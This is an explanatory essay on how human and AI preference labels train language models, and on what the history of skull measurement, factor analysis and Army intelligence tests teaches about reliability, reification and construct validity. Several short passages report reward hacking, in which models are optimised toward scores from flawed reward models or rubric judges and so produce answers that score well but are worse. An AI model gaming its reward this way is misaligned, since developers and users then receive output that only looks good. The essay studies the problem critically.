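# Lessons from the history of human measurement for building preference datasets

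## Preference datasets and the vocabulary of measurement

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate AI responses and people's recorded judgements of which response is better. AI developers use these datasets to train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who judge the responses are called annotators, and they may be paid or volunteer. Their task resembles a taste test, but developers treat the result as a measurement, a number that stands for what people want.

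For two centuries, statisticians, psychologists and pollsters have measured people's bodies, minds and opinions, and some of their mistakes took decades to find and correct. Preference datasets may repeat some of these mistakes. To judge which ones, the reader needs to know how AI models learn from human choices, and a few terms from these older fields.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

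The classic method for using people's choices to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes an early and influential example, InstructGPT, which is OpenAI's reworked version of GPT-3.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Before the comparison stage, the model has already learned from about 13,000 prompts with example answers. In the comparison stage, it writes several answers to a prompt like this one. An annotator reads them, guesses what the person who typed the prompt wanted, and ranks the answers from best to worst. OpenAI showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time to save labour, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. If the annotator ranks answer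 A, which is practical, above answer B, which is cheerful and vague, the dataset records the prompt, the two answers and the preference for A, but not the reason for it.

The next step is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a single number. OpenAI fitted its reward model to rankings on some 33,000 prompts, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, to adjust it until preferred answers tended to score higher. In a test with five groups of annotators, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by a group whose rankings were not.

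No annotator takes part in the last stage. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, because the scores are imperfect and a model optimised too hard for them will drift into bad answers that score well. The choice of A over B thus makes the model slightly more likely to give later users practical answers, on careers and perhaps on much else. Many such choices together had a large effect. Annotators preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

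InstructGPT's annotators often disagreed with each other. Those who produced the training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A separate group, who produced none of the training data and had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed on 77.3%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) had reported about 73% agreement on the narrower task of judging summaries. To save money, OpenAI gave most InstructGPT comparisons to only one annotator, so the recorded preference was usually one person's view.

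### How practice has changed by 2026

AI models now supply many of the preference labels. Anthropic did this on a large scale in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model receives two responses and a written principle, such as one against encouraging violence, and picks the response that fits the principle better. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label costs less than one cent. After some early debate, AI feedback became the default.

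Mathematical answers and code can often be graded without a judgment of taste. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Someone must still decide whether to reward anything besides correctness, such as style or length, and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes that decision as one of the central difficulties of reinforcement learning.

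For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly write rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria on which a judge, often another AI model, separately scores a response. A weighted sum of the scores can serve as the reward. In an example from Lambert, a museum curator must suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The hard rule is to name exactly five, and a softer principle is to use engaging language.

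Rubrics make a reward easier to inspect, but they are still a proxy for quality. The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguish two faults. In the first, the AI judge used in training passes a response on a criterion that stronger judges mark as failed. In the second, strong judges using the rubric favour a response that equally strong judges without the rubric rate as worse.

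Current models mix these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each against reward models for that field's criteria of success. DeepSeek then merged the experts into one model. Anthropic (2026) reports that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, towards the values in a written constitution, on data that includes other models' output and may include user feedback.

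Human preferences still matter on questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and a small contract for such data costs about $500,000. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not public how much of this data, compared with AI labels, goes into the newest models. People also write the constitutions used for AI labelling, and they check AI judges against human labels. Cheaper AI labels therefore do not settle what human judgements measure, and the same question applies indirectly to AI judges that stand in for people.

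### Three uses of a preference

Such judgements have uses besides training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main collections. The training sets include Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and PRISM, an Oxford project that recruited annotators from many countries.

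Value elicitation means asking people or AI models questions meant to reveal what they value. Researchers use OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA, two sets of opinion survey questions, to compare a model's answers with those of real populations. The answers serve to describe the respondent's values, whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

A preference benchmark scores AI models or reward models against human preferences. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The votes produce a public ranking. Arena also sells a testing service to companies. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of that service's launch.

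One vote can serve several of these purposes, and Ziems and colleagues also list Arena as a source of training data. Evidence that a vote serves one purpose well does not show that it serves the others. For example, votes may reliably show which chatbots visitors enjoy but still be a poor guide to what a chatbot should value.

### Reliability and validity

If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too high, someone who weighs 70 kg and steps on it three mornings in a row will see 73 kg each time. The scale is the instrument, and body weight is the construct, meaning the attribute that the measurement should capture. Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, and this scale is fully reliable. Validity is how far evidence supports reading the number as a measure of the construct, and here the number overstates body weight by 3 kg.

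In preference labelling, the construct usually has a name such as "helpfulness". The instrument is everything used to turn the annotator's opinion into a recorded label: the instructions, the question, the permitted answers (with or without a tie option) and the scoring rule.

Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but not by itself of validity. Annotators can share a bias, just as scales from one factory can share a fault. Those scales would all show the same wrong weight for a person, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the error. Detecting it takes an outside check, such as a weight of known mass.

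Annotators who follow the same instructions can share the same fault. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward humility about what a model knows, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Higher agreement among these annotators would not have exposed the problem. OpenAI also had annotators put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers said these were what they really cared about. Annotators could agree equally well under either instruction, even though they were measuring different things.

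A scale that adds 3 kg to every reading still gives the correct difference between two people's weights. Similarly, a reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The harmful errors in preference data are those that favour some responses over others, such as a taste for hedged answers that annotators share.

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not biases that annotators share. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion gave them a common interpretation of the task, but that interpretation could have been wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had already called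 it perilous to test a model with the same pool of annotators who trained it. A model can do well on such a test by matching the annotators' judgements, even if those judgements fail to capture what matters.

A single annotator can also be consistent but off target. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That person may give the same answers month after month, but about a construct nobody meant to measure. The problem is sharper with AI judges. Lambert quotes a rule of thumb from the field that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. If the rule holds, an AI judge's errors are largely consistent, like those of the faulty scale.

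Low agreement among raters can come from differing standards as well as from carelessness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when ratings match and is near 0 when they do not, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The study attributes this to different professional ideas of what a good response is, not to carelessness, so an average of the three ratings would be hard to interpret.

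### Three older sciences of measurement

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF back through philosophy, economics and control engineering. Over that history, RLHF acquired the assumption that all of people's preferences can be quantified and measured. Three other fields have measured people for a long time and have made mistakes in doing so.

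Anthropometry is the measurement of the human body. From the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet compiled heights, weights and chest girths to look for regularities in human populations. Armies measured recruits, and in the 1880s the Paris police adopted Alphonse Bertillon's system of body measurements to recognise repeat offenders. Anatomists measured skulls to rank races.

Psychometrics measures mental attributes such as intelligence and personality. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published an intelligence test in 1905, after the French government asked how schools could identify children who needed special teaching. During the First World War, the US Army tested about 1.7 million men. Schools, employers and clinics then began using such tests, and the technical use of "reliability" and "validity" developed from this work.

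Survey science measures opinions and attitudes by asking a sample of people questions. It took its modern form in the 1930s, when George Gallup began selling regular polls to American newspapers. Advertisers and governments soon became customers too. Preference labelling borrows directly from survey science. Many annotators use a graded scale to mark how much better one response is than another, and Lambert notes that this scale descends from a survey tool the psychologist Rensis Likert published in 1932.

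### When a failure counts as a recurrence

Parallels between these fields and preference labelling prove little on their own. Claiming that a historical failure has recurred in preference labelling requires data that show the same mechanism at work.

At least three mechanisms could produce InstructGPT's agreement rate of about 73%. All annotators might share one view and slip, independently, on about 16% of comparisons. They might agree completely on 45% of comparisons and in effect choose at random on the rest. Or 16% of them might hold a settled taste opposite to everyone else's. The agreement rate cannot distinguish these cases, yet they need different remedies. Collecting more labels per comparison would correct the slips, but it would also let the majority outvote a minority with a different taste. Giving the same annotators the same comparisons twice would do much to distinguish the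 cases, because people with a settled taste repeat their answers and people who choose at random often do not.

A safeguard counts as adopted when developers or dataset builders document it as ordinary practice, partly adopted when only some of them use it or when they use a weakened form, and absent when the public record shows no use of it in preference work. Early RLHF, for example, partly adopted repeated labelling. Stiennon's team collected several labels for a subset of its comparisons, while most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label.

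According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. A company may also use a safeguard and never mention it, so a finding of "absent" means only that the safeguard does not appear in what developers have published.

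## Reification: treating a category or a score as a thing in people

Reification means treating a category or a statistical summary as a real thing inside people, without evidence that it is one. It differs from measurement error, such as a faulty bathroom scale giving the wrong reading for a weight the person really has. Reification can happen even when every measurement is correct, because the mistake is in what people take the number to stand for.

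Reification also differs from useful abstraction. A cost-of-living index combines thousands of prices into one number, and governments use it to adjust pensions without supposing that the index exists outside the calculation. Someone reifies a summary by drawing a conclusion that holds only if the summary is a thing in its own right. For example, they might say that a girl did well on a test because she is highly intelligent, when the test is the only evidence of her intelligence.

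### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, began collecting human skulls in 1830 and eventually owned about a thousand. He sorted them into five races, following the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, and measured the volume of each braincase by filling it with seed and, later, lead shot. In his 1839 results, the averages ranged from 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians" to 78 for "Ethiopians" (Africans), with "Americans" (Native Americans) at 80. Morton believed that the races had separate origins, and his rankings became a scientific argument for slavery.

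In a 1978 article and again in his 1981 bestseller *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias. Gould calculated that when Morton switched from seed to shot, the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches and the Caucasian average by only 1.8. Because seed, unlike shot, packs down under pressure, Gould suspected that Morton had pressed extra seed into white skulls and filled African ones lightly.

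Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a volume. They found seven clear errors that did not favour white skulls, and concluded that Morton had not manipulated his data. The three skulls whose volumes he overstated most were two he classed as "Negro" and one Seminole. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that the remeasurement could not settle the matter, because Gould had already accepted the measurements Morton made with shot and based his case on the gap between those and the ones Morton made with seed.

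The missing seed measurements were in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue, where he had noted them by hand. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, compared them with the later shot figures for the same skulls. The average rise was 1.9 cubic inches for African skulls and 3.4 for Caucasian ones, the reverse of Gould's pattern. Only five of the 29 African skulls from 1839 are in that comparison, so it does not clear Morton completely. Morton had borrowed many skulls in 1839 and never remeasured them, so Gould was comparing averages of different sets of skulls, which probably produced the gap he found.

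The best evidence suggests that Morton measured fairly, but his conclusions were still wrong. Mitchell shows how by comparing him with the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann, who published measurements of 248 skulls in 1836. Tiedemann's data give nearly the same order of racial averages as Morton's, but Tiedemann looked at the ranges and never calculated the averages. Neither man explained why his chosen statistic was the right one. Measured by the weight of millet seed each skull held, African skulls ranged from 25 to 54 ounces and Caucasian skulls from 28 to 57, and Tiedemann concluded that anatomy gave no reason to place Africans below Europeans.

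An average describes a race only if the race is a real unit with a typical member. Quetelet had made a similar assumption with his "average man". Lewis and colleagues, who defend Morton's measurements, point out that most human variation lies within populations, that skull size varies largely with climate, and that Native American peoples span the full range of averages. Morton himself had noted that the Iroquois average came within two cubic inches of the Caucasian one, so his average of 80 for "Americans", though calculated correctly, would have been a poor estimate for an Iroquois skull.

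Remeasuring the skulls could not expose this problem, because everyone who did so sorted them by Morton's labels. A better test is to compare the variation within groups with the variation between them, and to check whether another grouping, such as by climate, explains the measurements better.

### Spearman's general factor

People can also come to treat a score as a thing. The most famous case began with a table of correlations, which run from 0 when two sets of marks are unrelated to 1 when they match perfectly. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported these correlations for boys at a preparatory school. In the table, "pitch" means the ability to tell two close musical notes apart.

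| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every number is positive, and the numbers mostly shrink towards the right and the bottom. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this paper, explains such a pattern with hidden quantities called factors. Suppose that each boy has some amount of a single factor, g, and that his marks in each subject depend partly on g and partly on something peculiar to that subject. Two subjects are then related only through g. A subject's correlation with g is called its loading, and the correlation between two subjects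 equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.63. Factor analysis starts with the table and finds the loadings that best reproduce it.

If one factor is enough to explain the correlations, any two rows of the table should be proportional. Classics correlates at 0.78 with English and 0.63 with music, a ratio of 1.24. The same ratio is 1.25 for maths and 1.18 for French, so the fit is good but not perfect. A related technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the six marks that accounts for the most variation between boys. For this table, that total, called the first component, accounts for about 68% of it.

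Spearman concluded that "there really exists a something", which he provisionally called General Intelligence. He left its nature open and said it might be a group of functions. But he also proposed to measure it and to base public examinations on it. He thought that a test of telling musical notes apart, lasting a few minutes, was almost as good a sign of it as a child's place in the arithmetic class.

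### Thomson's counterexample

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed from 1916 onwards that the same pattern can arise without any such thing. He used dice, but a thought experiment also shows this. In it, the mind has 1,000 independent abilities, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each of six tests draws on a random 500 of these abilities, and the score is their sum.

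Any two of these tests will share about 250 abilities. If each ability adds one unit of variance, every test has a variance of 500 and every pair has a covariance of about 250, so every pair correlates at about 250/500, or 0.5. When six tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component has a variance of 1 + (5 × 0.5) = 3.5 out of a total of 6, or 58%. An analyst who saw only the scores would report a strong general factor, although the model contains no general ability.

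Tests can also draw on different shares of the abilities. Tredoux (2025) shows in *A gaggle of g's* that tests using fractions *p* and *q* of the pool correlate at the square root of *pq*, which is again a product of two loadings, √*p* and √*q*. Thomson's model, too, therefore produces Spearman's proportional rows.

Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, thinks this amounts to accepting general ability. If every ability can contribute to every test, each one is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has merely replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". The objection has some force, because Thomson's model does assume a common pool of abilities. But the two accounts predict different effects from an intervention. On Spearman's account, anything that raised g would raise all six scores, whereas on Thomson's, strengthening one ability would slightly help the tests that use it and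 do nothing for the rest. Correlations cannot show which account is right. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found the two models statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone replaced the single general factor with several "primary abilities", such as verbal comprehension, number and spatial reasoning. When an analysis has more than one factor, the analyst can redraw them without changing the fit, just as a surveyor can map the same field with north and east axes or with diagonal ones. One set of axes gives a general factor plus a contrast between verbal and spatial skill, and another gives a verbal factor and a spatial factor. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) mentions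 a further model, called mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, so a general factor appears by adulthood although none existed at the start. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, which gives practice in reasoning.

Defenders of g have a serious case. Thurstone's primary abilities correlate with each other, so a general factor reappears one level up. The 2004 *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* describes wide agreement on a hierarchy of abilities with g at the top. Tredoux notes that vocabulary questions and abstract pattern puzzles both load heavily on g, though they look nothing alike. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), though critical, reports that current research attributes nearly half of the variance in IQ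 scores to g and that intelligence researchers link IQ to health, schooling and careers. Thomson did not oppose testing either. According to Ian Deary's lecture *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group once distributed more than a million tests in a year, and he conceded in his obituary of Spearman that there probably was a general factor.

This evidence supports g as a summary but does not show that g is one thing, because the sum of Thomson's 1,000 abilities would also predict school results. Gould made the charge of reification famous. Specialists received his book coldly, as *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* recounts, but the more technical part of the field has moved some way towards the cautious reading. Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova (2021) observe in *Values in Psychometrics* that psychometricians once took hidden variables for innate entities and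 now often treat them as summaries of data. Mental testing's main remedy for reification is to treat hidden variables this way and to check whether a rival model fits equally well.

### One score for what people want

A reward model resembles a one-factor analysis because its designer decides in advance that there will be one number. If half the annotators prefer brevity and the other half prefer warmth, the model will still give every response a single score, and that score may predict choices fairly well. So the existence of the score is not evidence that people share a single quality called "human preference".

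It is less clear whether developers make this mistake. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to broader human values. Lambert and colleagues likewise describe a reward model as a target for optimisation, not an accurate picture of human values. They also warn that writing on RLHF uses "value" both for an estimate of future reward, as in reinforcement learning, and for a moral principle, as in ordinary speech. They quote an early and influential 2018 proposal that held that reward modelling could serve any ethical paradigm given enough feedback. That claim comes closer to reification, since it rests on the assumption that the feedback already contains the ethics and that more feedback will bring them out. Still, the best-known technical papers deny that their methods capture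 human values in general, and there is little evidence that developers are repeating the mistake.

A preference benchmark offers a closer parallel to Spearman. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, present HUMAINE, for which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The three work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. They chose four of the benchmark's five dimensions after a pilot study that used factor analysis "to identify the core drivers of user preference". Factor analysis finds answers that rise and fall together. As Thomson showed, it cannot by itself establish that anything drives them, and ratings of different qualities may move together simply because a judge who likes a response rates it higher on everything. The wording has done little harm so far, because HUMAINE uses the dimensions only as questions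 to ask people. Asking them separately also reveals differences that a single total can hide. Grok 3, for example, ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare IQ tests with machine learning benchmarks at length. Both score performance on a chosen set of tasks, and often combine the results into a ranking. Intelligence, they argue, is a thick concept, meaning one used to describe and praise at the same time, like "healthy" or "open-minded". Someone therefore has to decide which abilities deserve to count, and cannot settle that with statistics. Defining intelligence as g does not avoid this decision, partly because g may change with the tasks in the test. Their example from machine learning is SuperGLUE, a benchmark whose designers present the average score on eight language tasks as a measure of progress towards general-purpose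 language understanding. They prefer HELM, a benchmark whose designers treat the choice of tasks as a value judgement and list what they left out.

The two also see a shared danger in how tests are validated. Testers validate an IQ test by showing that it predicts outcomes people care about, such as exam results or careers, and a benchmark designer must likewise choose which real-world uses the score should predict. A third parallel is that low scores can lead to worse performance later. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, their later scores suffer, and the first test seems to have revealed something fixed about them. Similarly, a type of AI model that does badly on popular benchmarks attracts less investment and falls further behind.

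This position paper makes a structural argument and includes no experiment showing that anyone has reified a benchmark score. The parallel is also weakened because Spearman inferred a hidden cause from correlations, while SuperGLUE's designers chose to take an average, which doesn't commit them to a hidden cause. But the point about thick concepts applies well to preference data, because calling a response "helpful" both describes and praises it.

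### Do people in one group share one preference?

The demographic labels that researchers attach to annotators may be a successor to racial typology. Preferences do differ between groups. In HUMAINE, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. But these are averages, like Morton's, and they don't measure how much two Britons over 55 agree with each other.

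The ecological fallacy is reasoning from a group's average to its individual members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic groups help predict individual ratings, the kind of check that nobody ran on Morton's categories. They took ratings of toxic online comments by 5,002 Americans and trained a model to predict each person's ratings. Then they added a component shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of similar sizes. On a 0–100 measure of accuracy, predictions for women scored 62.23 with no groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant for any trait. However, the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so a group label might still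 help predict the ratings of someone it had no data on.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested that case with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators across five tasks, which included judging offensiveness, politeness and the safety of conversations with AI. When the training data contained other ratings by the same person, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. But the gain came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data and therefore identified them. Using an arbitrary ID number for each person worked much better. For annotators whom the model had never seen, the four traits added almost nothing. Both experiments used broad traits and fairly small models, and neither predicted choices between two responses, so a more specific trait could still matter for a more specific question.

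A trait can have a large average effect and still explain little of the variation in people's judgements. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed judgements of whether tweets were sexist. The odds that a Black annotator would apply the label were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. Yet differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving 8% for demographics and all unexplained variation combined. Developers would therefore lose real information by leaving out Black annotators, but they would often be wrong if they used race to predict an individual annotator's answer.

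Some researchers do make that kind of guess. In demographic prompting, they tell a language model to answer as, say, a Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree, and use the output in place of a person's label. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes can lower agreement with human labels. An example from *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, suggests why the method works poorly. Its "demographics-driven" profile of one user describes a retired, never-married man aged 55 to 64 who has a vocational education and is a native speaker. The man himself said he cares about teamwork and unity, which nobody could have worked out from the profile.

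People can also make the mistake of treating a country as if it had a single opinion. The GlobalOpinionQA study compared a model's answers with the full distribution of answers in each country, which preserves disagreement among its citizens. When the study prompted the model to take a particular country's perspective, its answers moved closer to that country's but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Maps of the world's values, such as Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's, place each country at a single point, which makes it easy to forget how much people within a country differ.

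*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that short descriptions of a person's values, which a language model wrote from that person's earlier ratings, held more usable information about the person than demographic traits did. Groups formed from these profiles also explained more than groups formed from the most predictive traits. But a profile is easy to reify too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset and found that personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, such as how much they liked long answers, but a typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate those tastes reliably, so the small gain does not mean that everyone wants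 the same thing.

Preference research has partly adopted the safeguards. Researchers have tried random regrouping, but it is not a routine check on datasets. The data needed for such checks are becoming more common. Gould praised Morton for publishing his measurements skull by skull, which let others test his conclusions, and PRISM and HUMAINE have likewise released individual participants' judgements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) goes further with Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset in which several people judge the same prompt. With data like these, anyone can check whether two annotators from the same group agree more often than two from different groups. That check is impossible when each comparison has only one annotator, as most of InstructGPT's did.

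## Construct validity: whether a label measures what its name says

A score can be repeatable and reflect something real about people, yet still have the wrong name. The best-known case is the US Army's intelligence tests of the First World War. Psychologists built the tests to sort recruits, and within a few years one of those psychologists cited the results as proof that emigrants from some nations were born less intelligent than emigrants from others.

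### The Army tests

Recruits who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the rest took Beta, which required no reading. The Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham, who had helped revise the tests, reprinted both in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). One section of Alpha gave the men four minutes to answer 40 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Crisco was a patent medicine, disinfectant, toothpaste or food product, and whether Christie Mathewson was famous as a writer, artist, baseball player or comedian. A man raised in America was far more likely than a recent immigrant to know that Crisco is a cooking fat and Mathewson was a pitcher.

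In Beta, a demonstrator silently acted out each task at a blackboard, and orderlies urged the men on with a few permitted words, such as "Good" and "Hurry up". The men traced mazes, counted cubes in drawings and filled in the missing parts of pictures, including the horn of a phonograph.

Army statisticians later converted all the scores to a single scale from 0 to 25, derived from 1,047 men born in English-speaking countries. White recruits born in the United States averaged 13.77, and those born abroad averaged 12.05. Brigham then grouped the immigrants by how long they had lived in the country.

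| Years in the United States | 0–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 11.41 | 11.74 | 12.47 | 13.55 | 13.82 |

Immigrants who had lived in America for more than 20 years scored as well as men born there. The obvious explanation is that the tests partly measured familiarity with American life. Brigham tried to test one version of this, that scores rose with length of residence because immigrants' English improved. If so, he reasoned, Alpha scores should rise and Beta scores should stay level. Both rose by about 1.1 points. He concluded that the scores reflected inborn ability, and that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before.

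That inference works only if English is the only thing an immigrant learns that helps on the tests. Twenty years in America would also make a man more used to pencils, printed forms and being hurried. Brigham wrote that if the tests did contain some "typically American" situation, "we are indeed fortunate, for this is America", and he counted adjustment to the test as part of intelligence. Under that definition, no result could have shown him that the tests measured something other than intelligence.

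Brigham then ranked a "Nordic" race above "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" Europeans, with Black Americans last, and called for highly selective immigration. Congress sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924, though historians dispute how much the tests influenced that decision. In 1930 Brigham retracted his conclusions, writing that his own study "was without foundation". He accepted that Alpha's sections measured different abilities, so it made no sense to add their scores together and then combine the total with Beta. He also accepted that tests in English could not fairly compare people who had grown up speaking other languages.

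### Which of Gould's charges survive

Stephen Jay Gould, who had accused Morton of bias, also attacked Beta in *The Mismeasure of Man*. He gave the test to 53 Harvard students, most of whom could not finish some sections in time. He argued that recruits must have been too confused and frightened to show any ability. Russell Warne and colleagues replied in 2019 with *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test*.

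Several of Gould's criticisms of the Army's Beta test fail. Only 4% of the men scored below 10 points out of 118, though he wrote that vast numbers had scored zero. The Army's psychologists chose the short time limits after trying longer ones on hundreds of men. Beta scores correlated at 0.81 with Alpha and at 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, an intelligence test given to one person at a time. Warne and colleagues also gave Beta to 205 students, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with the college admissions scores they reported but at only 0.14 with their grades.

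Other criticisms are correct. Examiners told the men taking Alpha what the test was for but did not tell the men taking Beta. Some recruits took their test sitting on the floor. Camps also used different rules to decide who was literate, which Warne and colleagues agree makes comparisons between camps, or between Alpha and Beta, unreliable at best. Brigham's combined scale depended on comparing Alpha with Beta. A group of 4,893 men who took both tests averaged 10.8 on the combined scale when statisticians converted their Alpha scores and 12.2 when they converted their Beta scores. That gap is nearly as large as the one between immigrants and the native-born. Many of these men took Beta because they had done badly on Alpha, so some improvement was likely anyway, but scores that depend this much on the choice of test cannot support fine comparisons between nations.

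The defence of Beta therefore supports only a narrower claim than Brigham's, that the test ranked individuals on something related to reasoning and schooling. Beta did not show that nations differ in inborn intelligence, and the Army's own figures count against that reading. Among men who had finished eighth grade, the median Beta score of the native-born was only 1.9 points higher than that of immigrants, and among those who had stopped at fourth grade, the immigrants did slightly better. Brigham rejected comparing races only at equal levels of education because he thought that people with less ability got less schooling. But he needed separate evidence for that, since using the gap in test scores to prove it would be circular.

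### What counts as evidence for a name

In the 1920s the psychometrician Truman Kelley defined validity as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure" (quoted by Wijsen and colleagues). This is the classic definition, but it gives no method for checking whether a test is valid. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on this problem between 1950 and 1954. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, two psychologists connected with the committee, developed the committee's most important idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

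The committee had found four kinds of evidence in use. A test has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome, such as success in officer training, and concurrent validity if it matches an outcome measured at about the same time, such as a soldier's present rank. It has content validity if its questions sample a subject fairly; a driving test, for example, should include parking. Cronbach and Meehl argued that an attribute such as intelligence needs the fourth kind, construct validity, because no single outcome or list of tasks defines it.

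The "practical judgment" section of Alpha shows why prediction alone cannot justify a name. It asked, for example, why soldiers wear wristwatches and why criminals are locked up. It distinguished recruits from residents of institutions for people with intellectual disabilities better than any other section, and Brigham defended it on that ground. But he also concluded that its items "did not measure or grade 'practical judgment' in any sense". He thought each question simply included a silly answer that trapped the weakest candidates.

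To establish construct validity, researchers first write down what the attribute should and should not be related to, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. They then derive predictions from it and test them. For instance, if Beta measures inborn intelligence, living in America should not raise anyone's score. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the study may be wrong, and researchers need new evidence to find out which. When immigrants who had lived in America longer scored higher, Brigham kept the test and concluded, without independent evidence, that more recent immigrants were less intelligent.

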